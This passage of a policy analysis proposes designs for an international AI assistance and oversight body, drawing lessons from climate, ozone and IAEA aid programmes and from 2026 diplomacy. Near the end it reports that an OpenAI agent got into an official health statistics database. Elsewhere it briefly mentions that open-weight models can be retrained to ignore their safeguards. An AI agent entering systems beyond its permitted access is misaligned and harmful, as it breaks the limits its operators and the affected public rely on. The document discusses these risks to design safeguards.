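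### The climate fund was slow to reach weak institutions

The Green Climate Fund's readiness programme is the closest of the three precedents in purpose. It has offered countries up to $1 million a year to strengthen the offices that deal with the fund, plan climate projects and prepare local organisations to receive larger sums.

The fund's Independent Evaluation Unit examined the programme in 2018 and 2023. It found that the support was useful but that approvals and payments took too long. It also found that countries with little capacity had trouble getting through the process, which required the kind of skilled staff they were seeking money to hire.

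Many governments also received the help through a "delivery partner", often a UN agency, instead of managing the money themselves. This protects the fund against misuse and may be the only quick option in a fragile state. But the partner's employees then get much of the practice in running a project. The UN's advisory body made the related complaint that existing UN funds do not always pay national governments directly.

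Delay could do even more damage in AI. If the imagined country spent six months on an application and waited another year for the money, the product it wanted to test might have been replaced twice. An AI fund could release a first $100,000 within 60 days based on a two-page request, and ask for a full plan only before the next payment. Some of those small grants would be wasted, but so would money spent on consultants to write 44 long applications.

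### Whether AI capacity has a target and a price

The ozone fund could set a price because it was paying to replace known chemicals at identifiable factories. The treaty set dates and quantities, and engineers knew how to make most of the replacements. Once a factory had changed its equipment and used up its old stock, little work remained.

AI capacity has no comparable end point. The UN's minimum package doesn't specify how many testers or how much computing a country needs, and any figure might be out of date within two years. The incremental cost is also hard to work out, because hospitals and universities would have bought some of the computers anyway.

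Some parts of the package, such as the 3,000-question test set for the nurses' assistant, could still have a target and a price. If two clinicians each spent ten minutes per question, they would need 1,000 hours in total, which would cost $15,000 at $15 an hour. Doubling that to pay for the rest of the work would give a price of $30,000 per language, or $3 million for 100 languages. The fund could set a ceiling near that price and ask independent speakers of each language to check a sample.

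Small national AI offices could also be funded at a standard rate. Paying all 92 vulnerable states the ozone fund's minimum of $60,000 a year would cost $5.5 million a year, and paying them $500,000 each would cost $46 million a year. The larger amount would pay for a real team in many poor countries and use less than a fifth of a $1 billion fund spread over four years. Each team's target could be to find at least seven of ten faults planted in a test product.

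This approach would leave out useful things that are hard to price, such as a regulator's willingness to reject a popular product. The fund could pay for these through ordinary grants and judge them later, because a formula would probably produce a number that looked precise but meant little.

### Duplicate funds, easy targets and corporate donors

Several other programmes may compete for the same money. In 2025, a summit on AI in Africa resolved to create a $60 billion fund, and the EU announced €200 billion of AI investment, most of which has little relevance to the poorest countries. *AfDB and UNDP Move AI 10 Billion Into Implementation* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that the African Development Bank and UNDP are preparing to start their own AI 10 Billion Initiative in five countries. According to the United Nations report, several recent announcements did not clearly identify their source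 of funding, and even if the African fund reached all 54 African countries, 48 vulnerable states elsewhere might be left out.

Duplicate paperwork takes up a lot of a small ministry's time. If five funds each wanted an application that took 200 hours and reports that took another 100, the imagined country would spend 1,500 hours a year on them, nearly a full-time job. Guterres proposes a platform where donors would meet every quarter, share their plans and agree on common measures. But each donor would still make its own decisions, and donors that are political rivals may not want to share plans. A single application form that all the funds accepted would require less trust among donors and save the ministry more time.

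The fund might also reward whatever is easiest to count. The United Nations report gives, as an example of effective help, a German training course after which over 87% of graduates had "implemented national AI strategies" within 18 months. It is unclear how an individual graduate implements a national strategy, and there is no comparison with countries that sent nobody. Guterres's suggested milestones for debt relief are also easy to meet without improving any public service, since they include training a set number of AI professionals and writing a strategy by a deadline.

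The independent evaluations that Guterres recommends would help if the evaluators could choose what to examine. They could pick ten trained inspectors at random and watch them test a product. The fund should also avoid tying a large payment to any single measure. If 10% of a grant depends on the planted-fault test, staff have a reason to prepare for it, but an unlucky result will not close the office.

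Guterres presents the fund partly as a way to create new markets, and told the New Delhi summit that it would benefit "the businesses building AI". He also suggests that companies could provide services at cost or below market rates in return for access to emerging markets and talent.

The proposal contains some safeguards. Contributions would be public, countries would have to request any donated services, and the advisory group would hear from civil society "without undue preponderance of commercial interests". But the steering committee would include donors, and companies are not excluded from those seats. If a cloud provider gave $50 million and the fund later bought $100 million of computing, the provider could profit from its donation by helping to choose itself as the supplier.

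The fund could prevent the worst of this by accepting companies' cash without giving them a vote on spending, and by buying computing through open competition. It should value donated services at the price of the cheapest suitable alternative. Otherwise, a company could claim to have given $10 million of computing that the recipient country could have rented elsewhere for $3 million.

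## One body or several

An international body that advises a government and later grades the result has a conflict of interest, similar to that of a cloud company that donates to an AI fund and then sells it computing. But combining such jobs also has advantages, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has combined them for decades. It writes nuclear safety standards, supplies equipment and training, helps countries with their nuclear laws through a Legislative Assistance Programme, and inspects nuclear material to check that nobody has diverted it to weapons.

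### What a combined body gains and risks

The main advantage of a single body is shared expertise. An engineer who has tested AI assistants for nurses in ten countries knows which errors recur, and can help a colleague advise a parliamentary drafter on which ones suppliers should have to report. If the engineer and the adviser worked for separate organisations, they might never meet. Few people have these skills, so the two organisations would also compete to hire them.

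A combined body can also offer governments help in return for accepting rules. The NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) proposes a single framework, with annexes for governments to negotiate, covering frontier-model evaluation, access to technology and the alignment of national rules. A government that mainly wants the technology would have a reason to accept the evaluation.

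Governments may hide their faults from a body that both helps them and reports on them. Suppose the medicines agency in the imagined country knows of ten faults in its own work. If it tells a confidential adviser about all ten, they might fix eight together within a year. If the adviser also published ratings, the agency might admit only four, and the adviser might find two more on its own. Fixing 80% of those six would leave about five faults instead of two. But if the agency never intended to fix anything, confidential advice would achieve nothing, while a published rating might at least embarrass the minister.

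A reviewer may also go easy on a colleague's advice. If the body's own lawyer designed an error-reporting form that nobody uses, the reviewer may find it easier to blame the nurses than the form. The World Bank had a similar problem when it ranked the governments it was advising. Separate staff help, but both teams still answer to the same director, who needs good news for donors.

### How an IAEA assistance project runs

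The IAEA's aid programme, called technical cooperation, has included projects to control tsetse flies, develop better crops and treat cancer. Some projects serve one country and others serve a whole region.

Suppose a country wants radiotherapy equipment for a hospital. Its government chooses the project, and IAEA staff check that a mature nuclear technique is the right tool and that the design is sound. The IAEA's guidelines for the 2026–2027 programme set the timetable for such projects.

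| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| January 2024 | The IAEA invites proposals |
| May 2024 | Governments submit lists of project ideas |
| August 2024 | Governments submit draft designs with work plans |
| February and April 2025 | IAEA staff review the quality of the designs twice |
| May 2025 | Governments submit final designs |
| November 2025 | A committee reviews the programme and the IAEA's board approves it |

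A government therefore waits about two years from the invitation to the start of work. That wait may be tolerable for a cancer clinic, but an AI product could go through several versions in that time. An AI body that copied the two rounds of review would need to complete them within a few weeks.

The country pays 5% of the core funding (€20,000 for a €400,000 project), at least half of it before work begins. The least developed countries are exempt. The government also handles customs, transport, insurance and maintenance.

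Every country that receives help must also have signed an agreement with the IAEA on the terms of assistance. The IAEA supplies radiation sources only after a country has also met the main international requirements for radiation safety. The safety department judges this from a database in which each government can see only its own entry. Confidentiality should make governments more honest, but the prospect of equipment gives them a reason to exaggerate. The IAEA limits this by adding its own information.

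An AI body could set a similar safety condition. For example, it might help a hospital adapt a model only after the health ministry has named someone with the power to switch the model off.

#### Who pays

Most of the money comes from a voluntary fund, and each member has a target share to contribute. According to the IAEA's *Technical Cooperation Report for 2024* (2025), members paid 95% of the €96 million target that year. Of 177 members, 111 paid in full, 16 paid part and 50 paid nothing. Those that paid nothing included poor countries such as Chad, but also New Zealand and Spain.

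The United States and China together supplied 41% of what the fund received, so losing either would substantially reduce its income. Additional gifts, often for particular projects, rose from 15% of the programme's total resources in 2015 to 25% in 2024, when those resources totalled €135 million.

Payments to the fund reached 99.6% of the target in 2025, according to G-77 and China (2026), a statement by the main bloc of developing countries to the IAEA's board. But the bloc complained that new resources for the programme had fallen overall, and that it was poorly funded compared with the agency's other work. It also called extra donations an unreliable substitute for the fund. In a combined AI body, the testers and the trainers would probably have the same argument over funding every year.

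#### What evaluators found

The IAEA's internal evaluators examine part of the programme each year. In *Evaluation of Technical Cooperation Activities in 2024* (2024), the Australian Permanent Mission to the United Nations in Vienna welcomes their finding that regional projects filled a gap that national ones had left. Its statement the following year, *Evaluation of Technical Cooperation Activities in 2025* (2025), reports that these projects had spread knowledge and built lasting networks. But high maintenance costs and a lack of local repair services put some of the equipment at risk. Australia contributes to these regional projects, so it has some reason to stress their success.

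An older American audit, *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2009) by GAO, the office that audits federal spending for Congress, was harsher. It found that the programme's measures of success mostly described its management. They included the number of members that had paid their full share, but not the number of additional cancer patients treated. The IAEA also did not routinely check two, three or five years after a project whether the country had kept it going.

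Some of this may have improved. The EEAS, the EU's diplomatic service, has since noted the IAEA's efforts to use verifiable indicators of results. But the IAEA had been giving aid for half a century before the audit found these gaps. An AI body should record the starting conditions before its first project begins, because nobody can reconstruct them reliably later.

### Helping countries under inspection

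Many governments see nuclear aid as part of a bargain. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept inspections, and in return they may share in peaceful nuclear technology. Even so, the IAEA does not limit its aid to states that accept the inspections.

In 2007, $43.2 million of the programme's $93.3 million, or 46%, went to states and territories without an additional protocol, an agreement that gives inspectors wider access. India, Israel and Pakistan, which never joined the treaty, received $24.6 million between 1997 and 2007. The head of the programme told GAO that within it "there are no good countries and there are no bad countries".

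Syria was the hardest case. In 2008, it wanted the IAEA's help with a feasibility study for a nuclear power plant while the agency's inspectors were investigating claims that it had secretly built a reactor. Syria was not fully cooperating with the investigation. Several governments objected to the project, but the IAEA's director general thought it wrong to block it before anyone had verified the claims, and the board approved it. The United States did not try to stop the project once the agency had promised to monitor it closely.

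Cutting off aid on suspicion would have punished Syria before any finding and might have made it cooperate even less. But approving the project also showed other governments that they could obstruct inspectors without losing aid. The IAEA did withhold some aid from Iran. It refused to support Iran's heavy-water reactor at Arak in 2006, and restricted its other projects in the country in 2007, after the UN Security Council had acted.

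American diplomats defended the open approach, telling GAO that paying the full American share kept up international support for the agency, including its inspections. This is plausible but hard to test, because nobody knows which countries would have resisted inspectors without the aid.

Countries that receive aid from the IAEA want to keep the functions apart. The G-77 and China told the agency's board in June 2026 that transferring technology was its "main statutory function", and that aid should carry only the conditions its statute allows. They also objected to an "integrated" approach to safety, security and inspections, and noted that the agency had stopped using the term in its safety and security reviews. Developing countries would probably oppose an AI body that made training depend on a good review, and some donors would insist on that condition.

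### Did civilian nuclear help spread weapons?

Matthew Fuhrmann argued in *Spreading Temptation* (2009) that peaceful nuclear cooperation makes weapons programmes more likely. Such cooperation trains scientists and supplies materials that also have military uses, which makes a bomb cheaper to build and leaders more confident of success. India, for example, made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes.

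Fuhrmann collected more than 2,000 civilian nuclear cooperation agreements that pairs of countries had signed between 1950 and 2000. After controlling for other influences, he found that countries with more agreements were more likely to start a nuclear weapons programme and to acquire weapons. The association was stronger for countries that also faced military threats.

Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow's *Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (2014) found that countries receiving IAEA technical aid related to the nuclear fuel cycle (the production and handling of reactor fuel) were more likely to pursue nuclear weapons. This study is more relevant to an AI body because it concerns aid from an international agency that was also responsible for inspections.

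The main objection to both studies is that a government that already wants a bomb has a reason to ask for civilian help. Suppose 10 of 100 countries secretly want a bomb, and half of those start a programme whether or not they get help. Eight of the 10 ask for help, as do 22 of the other 90.

| | Countries | Start a weapons programme |
|---|---|---|
| Received help | 30 | 4 (13%) |
| Received no help | 70 | 1 (1.4%) |

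The countries that received help would be nine times as likely to start a programme, even though the help had no effect. Researchers can control for known threats and rivalries, but not for a secret intention. Only a few dozen countries have explored building nuclear weapons, so a handful of cases can also change the results.

Other scholars dispute which kind of help matters. Matthew Kroenig's *Importing the Bomb* (2009) links the spread of nuclear weapons to sensitive assistance, such as weapon designs and plants for making weapons-grade material. Nicholas Miller, in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017), accepts that civilian programmes add technical capacity. But he argues that they also make a secret weapons programme easier to detect and sanctions more costly, which lowers a country's odds of building a bomb.

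These studies leave open how much civilian help contributed, but they give good reason to treat fuel-cycle help differently from help controlling fruit flies. The sensitive part of the IAEA's programme was also small. In 2007, nuclear fuel and materials technology and three other areas together received 0.8% of the money.

American experts who screened 1,565 IAEA proposals between 1998 and 2006 saw some risk in 43, and the IAEA approved 34 of those. The experts had seen only the titles of 97% of the proposals, so they may have missed some risky projects and flagged some harmless ones. The State Department said that no project in the countries it listed as sponsors of terrorism had been shown to help a weapons programme. GAO replied that nobody had enough information to be sure. GAO could not judge the IAEA's own screening either, because the agency restricted access to it.

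### Which AI assistance carries a similar risk

Most of the help the imagined country needs has little military value. A law requiring error reports and 3,000 nursing questions in a minority language do not help anyone attack a hospital. Model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, are different because someone who has them can run the model without the developer's safeguards, and the developer cannot take them back.

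| Assistance | Main risk | Can the provider withdraw it? | Reasonable precaution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal drafting | A government uses a vague offence against its critics | No | Publish the advice and refuse to work on such clauses |
| Language test sets | Developers train on the questions | No, once they are public | Keep some questions secret |
| Training in tests of hacking ability | Trainees use the same methods for attacks | No | Vet the trainees |
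| Rented computing | Users remove a model's safeguards, run attacks or spy on citizens | Yes, almost immediately | Identify users and keep records |
| A cluster the country owns | The same | Only by withholding parts and repairs | Agree on permitted uses and allow visits |
| Weights that are already public | Little is added, since anyone can download them | No | Test the adapted model locally |
| Weights of a closed frontier model | Dangerous use without safeguards, or theft | No | Give access through the developer's servers instead |

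The amount of computing also matters. A training run of 10²⁶ operations, once the threshold for reporting to the American government, would be far beyond a small shared cluster. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, the run needs

10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴ × 3,600) ≈ 69 million chip-hours.

A cluster that supplies 500,000 chip-hours a year would take almost 140 years to train a frontier model. But it could fairly quickly retrain an open-weight model to ignore its safeguards, or run many copies of it in a hacking campaign. A body that funds small clusters should therefore worry more about how people use existing models than about new frontier models.

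Miller's argument about detection may apply here too. If a country rents computing from a regional centre, the centre can see who is using it and roughly how much. If the country buys its own chips through a dealer, outsiders may not know. Refusing all help could push some governments towards buying their own chips.

The American experts' experience with project titles suggests a simple rule for screening applications. One page could be enough to apply for a test set, but an application for model weights or a large amount of computing should name the model, the number of chips and the people with access, and someone outside the aid department should be able to refuse it. The IAEA's *The TC programme cycle* describes a similar split, with one department managing the aid and the technical departments handling safety and inspection issues.

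### Four ways to organise the work

The work of an international AI body could be done by a central agency, a network of national institutes, existing UN organisations that divide it among themselves, or a club of willing states. The staff costs below are based on rough assumptions of $200,000 a year for each international employee and $150,000 for each national one.

| | Speed | Legitimacy | Expertise | Cost |
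|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central agency | Slow to create, because states must agree on a treaty or mandate | High if nearly every state joins | Broad, but developers may withhold models | $60 million a year for 300 staff |
| Network of national institutes | Fast | Low among countries outside it | Best for testing closed models | $3 million for a secretariat of 15, and $75 million for ten institutes with 50 staff each |
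| Existing UN bodies | Fast within one body, slow across several | High | Strong in health, education and telecoms, weak in frontier testing | Little new money, but more work for small ministries |
| Club of willing states | Fast while members agree | Low unless others can join and influence the rules | High if the main developers' governments belong | Members pay and may expect to control the work |

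In this example, the network costs more than the agency once the institutes are included, but the countries paying for them want their own testers anyway. The imagined country could not afford to join on those terms.

The UN already divides the work, though not by any clear plan. The G20 Interfaith Forum's *The First UN Global AI Dialogue Day 2, Part 2*, a participant's account, reports that the UN launched an AI Resource Hub at the July meeting in Geneva. UN bodies can also run events together, as ITU does with over 50 UN partners at its annual AI for Good summit, according to the IISD. But it is harder for them to agree which agency will respond to a health ministry's request.

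Clubs of countries can reach agreement sooner. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* describes how countries at France's 2026 G7 summit made commitments on child safety and discussed sharing information on incidents. France also involved India, Kenya, South Korea, Brazil and Egypt in the discussions, but the aim was still a common framework among advanced economies.

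No single design suits all the work. National institutes are best placed to test closed models because some already have access to them. The UN's scientific panel can explain the results to everyone else. UN bodies that already know the ministries are well suited to provide legal help and training, as long as one office receives each country's requests and passes them on. The staff who publish reviews should have a separate budget and director, and should see an adviser's notes only if the government concerned agrees. This arrangement would give up some of a single agency's bargaining power, but the IAEA rarely used that power even though it provided both aid and inspections.

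### What governments wanted at the end of 2026

The United States opposes any central authority on AI. At the UN in September 2025, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said that the US "totally rejects" attempts by international bodies to impose global governance on AI, according to Digital Watch's *UNGA 80, US rejects a centralised AI rulebook*. A year later, he told the Security Council that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", the Center on International Cooperation reports. President Trump has dismissed concerns about AI risks as a "hoax".

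The United States objects more to global authority than to cooperation. It belongs to the network of testing institutes, and the Center on International Cooperation describes a narrow deal with China on AI incidents. But a central agency without the United States would lack the government with the most influence over frontier developers. If the agency used the IAEA fund's scale of contributions, it would also lose a quarter of its funding.

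China is not opposed to international oversight within the UN, according to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026). It has also founded its own organisation, the World AI Cooperation Organization, which the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) describes as an independent intergovernmental body that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. The organisation's stated aim is to promote cooperation and governance so that AI develops in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction".

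The 29 founding signatories in July included Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan and Russia. The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* also lists Brazil, Cuba and Serbia. Fudan University (2026) reports that Brunei, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam signed two weeks later. This brought the total to at least 36.

The new organisation could become a club or something closer to a universal agency. PolicyCN's *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai* says the organisation is open to all sovereign states, and contrasts China's support for open-source AI with American export controls on chips and model weights. The foreign ministry's description of the agreement mentions no power to test models or inspect anyone. Membership might bring the imagined country training and technology fairly soon, but the country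 should ask who will screen the sensitive projects and whether members can criticise Chinese models.

Developing countries mostly object to being left out when others write the rules. Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner, the foreign minister of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, told the Security Council that developing countries "cannot be reduced to the role of mere users" and should not simply receive standards they had too little part in creating, according to Dunya News' *Developing nations demand greater say in AI governance* (2026). A club that offers them training but no vote would not address this objection.

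The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance gives every government a formally equal place. At its first session, Secretary-General Guterres named safety, red lines, capacity and transparency as his priorities. The co-chairs, from El Salvador and Estonia, concluded that "no single government, company or institution can govern AI alone".

But *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (NYU Center on International Cooperation, 2026) points out that the inclusiveness that makes the Dialogue legitimate also makes agreement harder. Governments committed to the process in 2024 but won't try to reach common understandings until 2027. Governments can therefore use the Dialogue to discuss what an AI body should do, but it is too slow to run one.

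Britain wants to work through the G20, a group of large economies, when it holds the presidency in 2027. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (UK Prime Minister's Office, November 2026) proposes a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The G20 is a useful place to try this because it includes both the United States and China. But it works by consensus, so either country could get the independent checks removed from the text. The imagined country has no seat there and would have to rely on others to speak for it.

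#### Sharing reports of incidents

Several of these plans include telling others when an AI system has done something dangerous. The American deal with China, the G7 talks and the British compact all cover incidents in some form. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that Yoshua Bengio asked at the Security Council for a common definition of AI incidents and a shared way to report them. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called for fast, accurate reporting and for secure channels to share new vulnerabilities with governments and operators of critical infrastructure.

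A small office for AI incident reports would be much easier to create than an agency like the one for nuclear energy. It would need a definition of an incident, a secure way to receive reports and a few experts to check the reports. But companies and governments would report less if the office could punish them, so it should probably leave penalties to national regulators.

It should also send warnings to countries outside the clubs. The Center on International Cooperation reports that on the day of the Security Council meeting, Australia's prime minister announced that one of OpenAI's agents had got into an official database of health statistics. Unlike Australia, the imagined country has no AI testers of its own and no close ties to Washington, so its hospitals might not find out about a similar intrusion unless someone abroad had a duty to tell them.
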